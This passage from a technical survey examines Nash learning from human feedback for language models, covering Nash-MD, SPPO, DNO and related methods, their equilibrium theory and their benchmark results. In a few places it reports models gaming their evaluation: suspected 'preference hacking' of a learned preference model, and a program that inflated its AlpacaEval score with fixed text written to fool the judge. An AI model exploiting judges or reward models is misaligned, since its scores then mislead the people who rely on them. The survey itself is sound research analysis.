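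Still, the guarantee is loose at the scale of the paper's experiment. With τ at 0.008 and 10,000 updates, the bound is 12.5. At that distance, the trained policy would give a typical response from the equilibrium about 270,000 times less probability than the equilibrium does. For comparison, the reference policy is at most 1/(2τ) = 62.5 away, because if it were farther it would beat the equilibrium in the regularised game. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take 1.25 million updates, each using exact win rates for every possible response.

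### From the theorem to a language model

Nobody can list every possible response to a prompt, so the version for language models works from samples. Nash-MD-PG (the last letters stand for policy gradient) repeats a short routine. It draws a prompt x, has the current policy write a response y, and has an opponent write a response y′. The preference model compares the two, and training then changes the policy's parameters in the direction

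∇ log π(y | x) · [P(y ≻ y′ | x) − 1/2 − τ · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))].

The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes y more probable. If y's win rate exceeds one half by more than the KL penalty, the bracket is positive and y becomes more probable. Otherwise y becomes less probable. A person could judge each pair directly, giving a 1 or a 0 to use in place of P(y ≻ y′ | x), but would have to be available at every step of training.

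The opponent is again a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies, with weight w on the reference. At w = 0 the model plays against itself (self-play), and at w = 1 it trains only to beat the model it started from. Sampling whole responses from the mixture is impractical, so the opponent mixes the two models' predictions one token at a time. The resulting distribution differs somewhat from the original mixture, and Munos and colleagues leave the difference for future work.

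Nash-MD-PG departs further from the theorem in two ways. It takes one noisy gradient step at each update instead of solving a small optimisation problem exactly, as Nash-MD does. It also keeps the reference policy's share of the mixture, w, fixed, whereas in Nash-MD that share falls towards zero during training. In a follow-up from the same group, *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) showed that if training with a fixed w converges, the resulting policy is the best reply to the mixture, and the mixture is the equilibrium of a game with the higher penalty τ/(1 − w). So unless w is zero, the trained policy isn't in general the regularised equilibrium, even if training works as intended.

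Munos and colleagues also tried Nash-EMA, an imitation of fictitious play that takes less computation. The model trains against a single network whose parameters are an exponential moving average of the model's own past parameters, so recent versions count most. Averaging parameters doesn't average the probabilities the networks produce, but the researchers justify parameter averaging as a rough approximation that had worked elsewhere in deep learning.

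### What a score cannot express

Munos and colleagues argue that NLHF has three advantages over RLHF: preference models can express more than reward models, they depend less on how the data were collected, and the equilibrium suits a population whose members disagree.

The claim about expressiveness is mathematically correct, because a preference model can represent a Condorcet cycle, which a score cannot. Whether this matters depends on how common cycles are. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if at least three people each rank n responses at random, with every ranking equally likely, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. They extend this to some distributions in which rankings are not equally likely. But people don't rank responses at random, and a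 cycle among a thousand responses may involve only poor ones that no trained model would give.

The paper's evidence on this point is slight. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the preference model agreed with the human choice about 78% of the time at its best, and a reward model of the same size about 76%. Cycles could explain some of that gap, but so could the fact that a preference model takes both summaries as input together and can compare them directly.

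Scores and win rates can also lead to different policies even when a score fits the preferences perfectly. In an example from the paper's appendix, response 1 has a score of 0, response 2 a score of log 9 and response 3 a score of log 2, and the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Without constraints, response 2 is best on either criterion. But if the policy has to give response 1 twice as often as response 2, the highest average score comes from giving response 1 two-thirds of the time and response 2 one-third. This mixture averages 0.73, against 0.69 for always giving response 3, yet always giving response 3 beats it with a win rate of 50/99. This can happen because a response's score keeps adding to the average however far ahead it is, whereas a win rate can't rise above 100%. A KL penalty is a softer constraint of this kind, so RLHF and NLHF can produce different policies even without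 cyclic preferences, although in this example the winning policy's win rate is only half a percentage point above 50%.

### Dependence on the data

A fitted reward depends on which responses were in the pool, as the paraphrases in the three-person cycle showed. A preference model doesn't have this problem if it has unlimited data and can represent any pattern of preferences, because its best prediction for each pair is the share of people who prefer the first response, however often the pair appears. Munos and colleagues see a practical benefit when developers alternate between training and collecting new comparisons. A reward model has to be refitted as the responses change, but a preference model can stay in use and take in the new data.

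How much this is worth again depends on how badly a score fits. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that Bradley-Terry fitting minimises the average error in predicted choice probabilities, measured by KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The weights matter only when no set of scores reproduces the true probabilities for all the compared pairs, because the fit must then trade accuracy on some pairs for accuracy on others. Pukdee and colleagues also find that scores can represent the preferences exactly if one generator supplies all the preferred responses and another independently supplies all the rejected ones.

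When no score fits the preferences, how developers pair responses can make RLHF perform much worse. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure a method's performance by its distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the method delivers. They assume that each user follows a Bradley-Terry model but that users differ. With enough data, their guarantee for NLHF is the same however the pairs are sampled. But RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair are sampled in a correlated way, for instance because developers mostly compare similar responses.

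The comparison changes when data are finite, as Munos and colleagues acknowledge. A preference model has far more to learn than a reward model, because a thousand responses have a thousand scores but form nearly half a million pairs. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) contains a theorem about which responses the data must cover. Under the Bradley-Terry model, covering the responses that a good policy would give is enough. With general preferences it isn't, even if the data include each of the von Neumann winner's responses at least half as often as the winner gives them. Knowing that a policy is unbeaten requires knowing how it does against every rival, including rivals whose responses hardly appear in the data.

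Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion for a method that doesn't change the model's parameters. It samples responses from the model, has a preference model compare every pair, and draws its answer from the equilibrium of the small game these comparisons define. They bound the gap between the result and a true equilibrium by 3εC, where ε is the preference model's typical error on pairs of sampled responses and C measures how badly the sampling covers the policies that might be played. Because C is defined over every possible policy, it equals one divided by the probability of the rarest response. With a thousand equally likely responses and an error of one percentage point, the bound is 30, although the gap can never exceed 1. They also construct cases in which no method can avoid an error that grows in proportion to εC.

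These are worst cases, and on three standard datasets their method clearly improved on the model it sampled from. But the worst cases show that what a preference model learns is insensitive to the data only in the limit of infinite data. With limited data, learning general preferences requires wider coverage than learning scores does.

### Diversity and the three-types example

Munos and colleagues describe three types of people and three responses to show that the equilibrium suits a divided population. Each type always prefers one response to the other in one pair, and is indifferent between the responses in the other two pairs. The number ε slightly shifts the three types' shares of the population.

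| | Share of people | Firm preference |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1/3 − ε | y2 over y1 |
| Type 2 | 1/3 + ε/2 | y1 over y3 |
| Type 3 | 1/3 + ε/2 | y3 over y2 |

Indifferent people split evenly, so the margin in each pair equals the share of the type that cares about that pair. The majorities form a cycle: y2 beats y1, y1 beats y3 and y3 beats y2. In a cycle of three, the von Neumann winner weights each response by the margin between the other two, so here it gives y1 and y2 a probability of 1/3 + ε/2 each, and y3 a probability of 1/3 − ε.

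Reward fitting ranks the responses by average win rate, which is 1/2 + ε/4 for y1, 1/2 − ε/4 for y2 and 1/2 for y3. A policy that maximises the fitted reward therefore always gives y1 if ε is slightly above zero and y2 if ε is slightly below. Munos and colleagues argue that the near-even mixture is better aligned with the diversity of the population, since each response is the favourite of one type. They also argue that it is more stable, because it changes smoothly with ε.

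The stability argument compares NLHF with RLHF without a KL penalty, a form that developers avoid. With the penalty, the RLHF policy also changes smoothly. If ε is 0.01, the fitted scores of y1 and y2 differ by about 0.02. With β at 0.1 and a reference policy that treats the responses equally, RLHF makes y1 only 1.2 times as likely as y2.

The claim about diversity has a deeper problem, which is that the equilibrium assigns population shares to the wrong responses. The probability of y3 equals the population share of type 1, whose only firm preference is for y2 over y1. If the equilibrium represented people in proportion to their numbers, type 1's share would go to y2.

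At a larger shift of ε = −1/3, type 1 makes up two-thirds of the population and the other types a sixth each. The equilibrium gives y3 two-thirds of the time, and y1 and y2 a sixth each. The group that firmly prefers y2 to y1 is twice as large as it was with equal shares, yet the probability of y2 has fallen from one third to one sixth. This is the same failure of monotonicity as in the earlier voting example. The larger lead of y2 over y1 weakens y1, which is the only response that beats y3.

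Type 1 has no complaint against y3, so we can't say the outcome wrongs the majority. But each response's probability comes from its usefulness in the game and doesn't measure how many people want it or how much they want it. The near-equal split at ε = 0, which looks like fair representation, comes from the symmetry of the example.

Disagreement alone doesn't produce a mixture, because the equilibrium puts all its probability on a Condorcet winner if there is one. Liu and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty and if no pair is exactly tied, the equilibrium mixes responses whenever there is no Condorcet winner, and that it then uses at least three. On a prompt with only two serious answers, NLHF without a penalty therefore always gives the majority's answer, just as fully optimised RLHF does.

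Liu and colleagues are more hopeful than this suggests, because a Condorcet winner becomes rare with many responses. With three people and random rankings, the probability that one exists falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of responses, and it falls faster with more people. They conclude that NLHF can preserve minority preferences without explicit regularisation. That follows only if real preferences among good responses resemble random rankings enough to form cycles. Even then, a response can keep some probability without its supporters being fairly represented, as the three-types example shows.

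### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested the algorithms on summarising Reddit posts. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries. The policy started as a smaller model trained to imitate human summaries, which also served as the reference policy. They trained an RLHF baseline and a dozen NLHF variants from this model for 10,000 steps each. They tried several values of the KL penalty and kept 0.05 for RLHF and 0.008 for the NLHF methods.

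No human judged the results. PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger Google language model, picked the better summary in 2,000 comparisons for each pair of models, which gives a sampling error of at most 2.3 percentage points either way. Its instructions were the same ones that the researchers had used to set up the preference model. These are the main win rates:

| Model | Mixing weight w | Against the starting model | Against RLHF |
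|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | – | 99.0% | – |
| Self-play | 0 | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| Best response to the starting model | 1 | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The Nash-EMA models scored between 32% and 51% against RLHF. Nash-MD-PG with a mixing weight of 0.125 beat every other model, making it the Condorcet winner in this small field. RLHF beat self-play, self-play beat one Nash-EMA model, and that model beat RLHF, but the margins were so small that this cycle may be sampling noise.

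The model trained only to beat the starting model did worse against it than every other trained model did. Munos and colleagues suspect "preference hacking", in which a model exploits errors in the preference model that work against one particular opponent. Their other results fit this explanation poorly. On the training objective, which uses the same preference model, this model also scored lowest against the starting model, at 93.3% compared with 96.5% or more for the others. If it had exploited the preference model, it should have scored highest there. Training probably did not come close to the best response to the starting model, possibly because a model that already wins nearly every comparison learns little from the next one.

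Munos and colleagues warn against reading the table as a contest between RLHF and NLHF. They wanted to show that NLHF can be put into practice, "not to show the superiority of a method over another one." The two approaches rely on different learned models, whose quality may account for part of any difference in results. The researchers also used the same settings for all the NLHF methods instead of tuning each one. The sampling error covers only the choice of summaries to compare. It leaves out random variation between training runs, which could explain why the win rate moves up and down between weights of 0.125 and 0.5. A model that beats thirteen others could also still lose to some other policy. The experiment measured only win rates, so it doesn't show whether the NLHF models gave more varied summaries.

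Calandriello and colleagues ran a similar comparison with more careful tuning. They chose the settings for each method separately, trained each one three times with different random seeds, and again used PaLM 2 as the judge. Nash-MD-PG now beat the RLHF baseline 72.9% of the time. That figure probably overstates its advantage, because they kept the baseline fixed and picked the version of every other method that did best against it.

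Nash-MD-PG lost its lead in the comparisons among the other methods, which are fairer. Online IPO, whose average update points in the same direction as self-play's, beat it 62.1% of the time. Online IPO learns from both responses in each pair, whereas Nash-MD-PG adjusts the probability of only one, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of opponent. But Calandriello and colleagues also tested a version of online IPO that samples from Nash-MD's mixture. It won 48.5% of its comparisons with the plain version, so mixing in the reference policy, which had seemed to help in the first experiment, made no measurable difference in this one.

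## 2024: self-play preference optimization

Several methods from 2024 do without Nash-MD's mixed opponent and use self-play alone. Their designers needed a proof that one policy can play both sides of the game, and a way to update a large model from comparisons without much computation.

### One policy in both roles

Sparring, the method that Dudík and colleagues adapted for search engines, runs two copies of a learning algorithm against each other. With language models this would mean keeping two large networks in memory, and training networks against each other is often unstable. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proved that the second copy is unnecessary. Suppose both copies start with the same policy. Because the margin of x over y is the negative of the margin of y over x, each copy sees the same payoffs for the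 same choices. Both therefore make the same update, and their policies stay identical in every round.

A short calculation shows why self-play then leads to the von Neumann winner. Write M(π, π′) for the average margin of policy π over policy π′, and let π_t be the policy in round t. Suppose the learning algorithm has "no regret". This means that over T rounds, its total payoff falls short of the best fixed policy's by at most R(T), where R(T)/T shrinks to zero. In self-play the algorithm's own payoff is always zero, because M(π_t, π_t) = 0. So for every rival π,

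M(π, π_1) + M(π, π_2) + … + M(π, π_T) ≤ R(T).

Dividing by T shows that no rival's margin over the average of the T policies exceeds R(T)/T. For standard algorithms R(T) grows like √T, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound. Swamy and colleagues prove that if one policy clearly beats all others, doubling the number of rounds is enough to roughly halve the bound. Both results concern the average policy, and the last policy may behave differently.

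Multiplicative weights is a standard algorithm with no regret. For language models, its update is

π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t | x)),

where P(y ≻ π_t | x) is the win rate of response y against the current policy and η is the step size. This is the reweighting step of Nash-MD without the mixing step before it. The methods below differ mainly in how they approximate this update.

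### Win rates as rewards

Swamy and colleagues' algorithm, self-play preference optimization (SPO), samples several attempts at a task from the current policy, has a judge compare them, and uses each attempt's share of wins as its reward. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then use this reward. The only change from RLHF is that the reward comes directly from the comparisons instead of from a fitted reward model.

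The researchers tested SPO on simulated control tasks rather than language models, with programmed rules in place of human judges. SPO compared each new attempt with a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones. The baseline was a reward model that the researchers refitted to new comparisons throughout training, so both methods received fresh judgments.

The first test had three options and three groups of judges. Each group had a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences formed a cycle. SPO came very close to the exact von Neumann winner for a range of group sizes, while the policy trained on the reward model typically ended up choosing only one option. In a second cyclic task, a simulated four-legged robot walked across a plane. A run lost to any run that ended in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice the run that ended farther out won. By symmetry, the equilibrium spreads the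 end points evenly over all directions. During training, the robot's end point moved in full circles, so the average over time resembled the equilibrium even though the current policy kept changing.

When the rule preferred the run with the higher true reward, SPO matched or beat the reward model, even though a score fits such preferences perfectly. When the judgments contained random errors, SPO did about as well as the reward model on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to SPO's lack of a fitted model, which would average out the noise.

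The last test used preferences that depend on the whole history of a run. The robot had to earn as much reward as possible, but no more than a fixed limit in the final quarter. An agent that earns reward at a steady pace can collect at most four times that limit. SPO consistently exceeded this total by earning quickly and then slowing down, while the agent trained with a reward model often failed to reach it. But this reward model scored each moment separately, so it could not represent a rule about the final quarter. A score for the whole run could have represented it, so this result is weaker evidence against using scores than the cyclic tests are.

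### Turning the update into a regression

Reinforcement learning with language models is costly and sensitive to its settings. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, avoid it by fitting the multiplicative-weights update directly. Their method has the same full name as SPO, but they abbreviate it to SPPO. Taking logarithms of the update gives

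log(π_{t+1}(y | x) / π_t(y | x)) = η · P(y ≻ π_t | x) − log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the new probabilities sum to one. Z(x) is an average of exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t | x)) over the policy's responses, and estimating it well would take many samples. SPPO replaces log Z(x) with η/2 and minimises the average of

[log(π(y | x) / π_t(y | x)) − η · (P(y ≻ π_t | x) − 1/2)]²

over responses from the current policy. A response that wins more than half the time becomes more probable, and one that wins less often becomes less probable.

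Replacing log Z(x) with η/2 is reasonable when the step size η is small. A policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so the average win rate of its responses is one half, and log Z(x) is close to η/2 for small η. Because the exponential function is convex, log Z(x) is never below η/2. Take the earlier cycle, in which judges prefer A to B with probability 0.7, B to C with 0.6 and C to A with 0.8, and a policy that gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each. A policy's probabilities must sum to 1, but the probabilities that SPPO aims at sum to 1.003 when η is 1, 1.08 when η is 5, and 3.4 when η is 20.

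Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000. They show in an appendix that if the responses have a strict order and the better one always wins, log Z(x) is closer to η than to η/2, which here would make it about 993 instead of 500. Training cannot reach such extreme targets, so in practice it takes a limited number of gradient steps towards them. The formula determines the direction of those steps, but the trained model is far from the result of an exact multiplicative-weights update.

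The preferences came from PairRM, a small open model with 0.4 billion parameters that takes two responses together and estimates which is better, so it can in principle express cyclic preferences. The researchers divided about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, among three iterations. In each iteration, the latest model generated five new responses per prompt, PairRM compared them, and training used the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked.

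### Learning from pairs

Since Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, it cancels when one subtracts one response's equation from another's. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, use this to avoid SPPO's approximation. For two responses y and y′, their loss fits

σ((1/η) · [log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − log(π(y′) / π_t(y′))]) to σ(P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t)),

where σ is the logistic function and every term depends on the same prompt. Rosset and colleagues also prove that each exact update produces a policy that beats its predecessor. They call this monotonic improvement, but it is compatible with going round in circles. In the cycle above, always answering C beats always answering A, always answering B beats always answering C, and always answering A beats always answering B.

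The practical version of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) replaces this loss with the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss. The current model writes several responses, a stronger model adds one, and an annotator rates them all. Developers then train on the pairs with a large gap in ratings, using the current policy as the reference. The DPO loss sets the target for each pair at 100%, while the exact loss can't set it above σ(1), or about 73%, because win rates differ by at most one. Rosset and colleagues justify this change by rescaling the rewards and keeping only pairs with a large gap, and they call the result "iterative DPO-like".

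Online IPO changes where the pairs come from. The original IPO (identity preference optimization) trains against a fixed opponent, which, as Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, gives no protection against stronger rivals. Its loss for a preferred response y and a rejected response y′ is

[log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′) / π_ref(y′)) − 1/(2τ)]².

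Each judgment is only a win or a loss, but minimising the squared loss averages these over many pairs. If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same pool, the best fit makes log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) equal to y's win rate against the pool divided by τ, plus a constant. Calandriello and colleagues' online version draws both responses from the current policy, so once training converges, the policy satisfies π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π) / τ), which is the condition for the regularised equilibrium.

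Yuheng Zhang and colleagues proposed INPO (iterative Nash policy optimization) in 2024. Its loss is similar, but it measures changes partly from the current policy and partly from the original reference policy. Its exact update resembles Nash-MD's, except that the opponent is the current policy rather than the mixture. Keeping the original reference policy in the update also changes the convergence guarantee. Cai and colleagues list INPO among the methods whose last policy approaches equilibrium, and SPO, SPPO and DNO among those where only the average policy does.

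### Scores on AlpacaEval

Most of these methods were tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, compares the tested model's response with one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. Because the judge tends to favour long responses, the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. The scores below compare small models from 2024 with GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have since overtaken.

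| Method | Starting model | Prompts | Preferences from | Iterations | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 60,000 | PairRM | 3 | 17.1% → 28.5% |
| SPPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 60,000 | PairRM | 3 | 22.9% → 38.8% |
| DNO | Orca-2.5, 7B | about 600,000 | GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 7% → 33% |

INPO reached 42.6% starting from a version of Llama 3 8B trained only to imitate good answers, using preferences from an open pairwise model. The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the starting models and the sources of preferences differ. For DNO, GPT-4 Turbo rated the training responses, wrote the model answers, judged the benchmark and supplied the opponent's responses.

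Methods that have nothing to do with equilibria can also score high on this benchmark. SimPO, which trains on a fixed set of pairs and assumes that each response has a score, brought Llama 3 8B Instruct to 44.7%. In 2025 other researchers reached 86.5% with a program that answered every prompt with the same text, written to fool the judge.

### The 2026 study of Direct Nash Optimization

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues at the software company Synopsys tested DNO independently in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026). They rebuilt the practical algorithm from its published description and, in 2024, applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. GPT-4o wrote one response to each of about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the model in training wrote five, working through a third of the prompts at a time. GPT-4o then rated all six responses from 0 to 6 in a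 single query. Training used pairs in which the better response scored at least five and the other at least two points less, or at least one point less if the better response came from the model in training and the other from GPT-4o.

They used AlpacaEval's prompts but made GPT-4o both the judge and the main opponent, so their numbers aren't comparable with the scores above. These are the length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o, with the average length of the responses in characters:

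| | Llama 3.1 8B | Length | Mistral 7B | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7% | 2,237 | 6.8% | 1,375 |
| Iteration 1 | 39.0% | 3,281 | 9.9% | 2,424 |
| Iteration 2 | 41.6% | 3,626 | 13.6% | 5,365 |
| Iteration 3 | 45.3% | 3,786 | 18.4% | 7,506 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 37.0% | 2,173 | 7.1% | 1,465 |

The trained 8B Llama model also scored above Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which reached 41.4%. When the 70B model replaced GPT-4o as the annotator, the 8B model reached 40.1%, keeping 62% of the gain. With Mistral Large as the annotator, the Mistral model kept 82%.

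Tsai and colleagues warn that GPT-4o's several roles could account for part of the improvement, since language models tend to favour text that resembles their own. Mistral's responses also grew to more than five times their original length, and the researchers did not check whether the length correction works for responses that long. They trained each configuration only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

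To see which ingredients mattered, they trained several variants of the Llama model in a separate set of runs:

| Variant | Length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Full procedure, five samples per prompt | 43.9% |
| One sample per prompt | 44.9% |
| No GPT-4o responses among the candidates | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o's response always counted as better | 35.2% |
| Only pairs in which GPT-4o's response won | 38.0% |
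| No pairs carried over from earlier iterations | 35.0% |

Using the teacher's responses and reusing earlier pairs made about equally large differences. The run without earlier pairs started from a different checkpoint, so the comparison is with the matching run that kept them, which scored 44.9%. Counting GPT-4o's response as better regardless of its rating also hurt performance, probably because the student increasingly wrote responses that GPT-4o rated above its own. By the third iteration, the Llama model's average rating was 0.26 points higher than the teacher's.

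The number of samples per prompt hardly affected the score. With one sample, every training pair sets a response from the model against one from GPT-4o, so the model's own responses never compete with one another. This run used a tenth as many pairs as the full procedure, yet scored a point higher. Without GPT-4o's responses, the model competed only with itself and scored seven points lower, though still 5.3 points above the untrained model. In these runs, the gains depended more on learning from a stronger model than on self-play.

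Without the length correction, the full procedure's advantage is less clear. Leaving out GPT-4o's responses lowered the score against GPT-4o by less than a point and raised the score against the older GPT-4 by almost two. The full procedure also produced the longest responses of any variant, so its advantage depends on how well the correction accounts for length.

### What explains the gains

DNO's annotator rated each response, which put the responses to a prompt in a single order. Such preferences contain no cycles, so the von Neumann winner always gives the top-rated response, just as a policy that maximises the rating would. DNO's gains in the 2026 study therefore did not come from handling cyclic preferences, an ability that Tsai and colleagues state they did not test.

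PairRM can express cycles, so SPPO might have benefited from them. For comparison, Wu and colleagues ran DPO on the same prompts, again with new responses and new PairRM judgments in each iteration. This iterative DPO reached 22.3% after three iterations, six points below SPPO. A few months later, *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (He, Yuan and Gu, 2024) reported a much better result for iterative DPO. Yuan and Gu had also worked on SPPO. The table below adds results from Snorkel AI and Contextual AI. All the runs started from Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 and used UltraFeedback prompts and PairRM.

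| Training method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 14.7% | 1,676 |
| SPPO | 28.5% | 31.0% | 2,163 |
| Iterative DPO, baseline in the SPPO paper | 22.3% | 23.4% | 2,189 |
| Iterative DPO, Snorkel AI | 26.4% | 30.2% | 2,736 |
| Iterative DPO, He and colleagues | 30.0% | 37.6% | 2,736 |
| Iterative KTO, Contextual AI | 29.7% | 33.2% | 2,521 |

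The two iterative DPO runs from overlapping research teams differ by 7.7 points, more than the six points by which SPPO beat its own baseline. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) learns from single responses marked as good or bad and does not model a game, but it also scored slightly higher than SPPO. The table does not show that DPO is better, because these are separate runs with different settings and the higher-scoring models wrote longer responses. However, it gives little reason to credit SPPO's score to its loss function.

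A gain on AlpacaEval also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better in general. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, the average score of He and colleagues' DPO model fell from 7.64 to 7.43 over the same three iterations. MT-Bench includes mathematics and programming, which their training prompts weren't designed for. On the five general tasks, the model's score was 9.14 at both the start and the end.

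There is also a mathematical reason to expect iterative DPO and SPPO to behave alike. Suppose that DPO uses the current policy π_t both as its reference and as the source of both responses in each pair. With unlimited data, the scores r that fit the comparisons reproduce each response's average win rate against the pool, as reward fitting does in general. The pool is now the current policy, so

E[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = P(y ≻ π_t), with z drawn from π_t.

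For small differences σ(t) is approximately 1/2 + t/4. Up to a constant, r(y) is then about 4 · (P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2). DPO multiplies each response's old probability by exp(r(y) / β), so its update is approximately

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp((4/β) · P(y ≻ π_t)).

This is the multiplicative-weights update with step size 4/β. In the three-response example above, where the policy gives A half the time, this approximation puts the scores at −0.1 for A, −0.3 for B and 0.5 for C, within about 0.02 of the exact fit. The approximation is less accurate when preferences are lopsided, and actual runs train on selected pairs, not random ones. Even so, refitting scores to the current policy's own responses can train the policy toward nearly the same target as a Nash method. Swamy and colleagues also suggest that RLHF or DPO might find the von Neumann winner on average if developers collect new comparisons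 and refit often enough.

Iterative DPO is therefore an imperfect control. Its good scores show that a special loss is unnecessary, but they can't separate the effect of the equilibrium objective from that of repeated training on new responses. One ablation of SPPO comes closer to separating them. Wu and colleagues estimated each response's win rate against the current policy from two samples instead of five, which makes the estimate much cruder. Five samples did better in the first iteration, but the difference shrank in later ones.

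Other results suggest that new data is the important factor. When Swamy and colleagues froze the reward model partway through training on their control tasks, performance consistently dropped. Tsai and colleagues cite two studies of language models whose results favour generating responses during training over learning from a fixed dataset. One of them found that updating the model that generates the responses only every few steps works about as well as updating it continuously. However, Tsai and colleagues did not train the original model by DPO on only the first iteration's pairs, with the same number of updates as the full DNO procedure. That experiment would show whether DNO's later rounds of sampling add anything.

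Swamy and colleagues' test with three options is still the clearest evidence that the objective itself can matter. The preferences formed a known cycle, both methods received new comparisons throughout, and only SPO found the equilibrium. But their data also differed, because the reward model learned from stored runs of earlier policies as well as runs of the current one. None of the language-model experiments repeated this test with a judge whose preferences were known to be cyclic.

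## 2024 to 2026: does training reach the equilibrium?

In Swamy and colleagues' robot experiment, the average policy over training resembled the equilibrium, but the current policy kept cycling. In theory, self-play guarantees only that the average approaches the equilibrium. Developers normally deploy the last policy, so from 2024 several research groups looked for methods that make the last policy converge. They also had to check what it converges to, because the usual way of stopping the cycling changes the equilibrium.

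### Why self-play circles its target

In the earlier cycle, judges prefer A to B with probability 0.7, B to C with 0.6, and C to A with 0.8. The von Neumann winner gives B half the probability, C a third and A a sixth. If self-play starts from equal probabilities, C wins 56.7% of the time against the current policy, while A and B each win 46.7%. One multiplicative-weights update with step size 1 changes the probabilities to 0.322 for A, 0.322 for B and 0.356 for C. This moves the policy towards C, the Borda winner, although the equilibrium puts the most weight on B. Once C becomes common, B gains because it beats C. Then A gains because it beats B, and C gains again because it beats A.

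The policy also drifts outwards as it circles. Let D_t be the KL divergence KL(π* ‖ π_t) between the von Neumann winner π* and the policy after t updates. One update with step size η changes it by

D_{t+1} − D_t = log Z_t − η · P(π* ≻ π_t),

where Z_t is the constant that makes the new probabilities sum to one. If the von Neumann winner uses every response, every policy ties with it, so the last term equals η/2. But log Z_t is never below η/2, and it is above η/2 unless all responses have the same win rate. The distance therefore can't shrink. In the example it rises from 0.0872 to 0.0883. Smaller steps slow the drift without reversing it.

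This problem depends on the cycle. If there is a Condorcet winner, π* always gives that response and beats every other policy. The last term then exceeds η/2, so small enough steps bring the policy closer to π*.

The average behaves better because each update multiplies a response's probability by a factor that grows with its win rate. If a response kept beating the average policy by a fixed margin, these factors would eventually push its probability above 1. With n responses and a uniform start, it follows that after T updates no rival's win rate against the average policy exceeds

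1/2 + η/8 + log(n) / (ηT).

For three responses, a step size of 0.1 and 1,000 updates, this is 52.3%. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) credits Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire (1999) with the result on averages, and James Bailey and Georgios Piliouras (2018) with the proof that the last policy diverges.

Deploying the average would mean keeping every intermediate model. In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) say they know of nobody who has combined language models this way.

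### What the KL penalty does to the target

Nash-MD and INPO stop the circling by pulling the policy towards a fixed reference at every update. Their last policies converge in theory, but to the regularised equilibrium, which satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π) / τ).

Economists call this a quantal response equilibrium and use it to model players who choose better moves more often but don't always choose the best one. All the NLHF algorithms that *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) covers are designed to find this equilibrium.

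How far it lies from the von Neumann winner depends on the penalty. For the A, B, C example with a uniform reference, solving the equation gives:

| Penalty τ | A | B | C | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (von Neumann winner) | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 50.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.161 | 0.487 | 0.352 | 50.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.196 | 0.366 | 0.437 | 52.2% |
| Very large | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 56.7% |

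At τ = 0.1 the most probable response is C instead of B, but the policy is still hard to beat.

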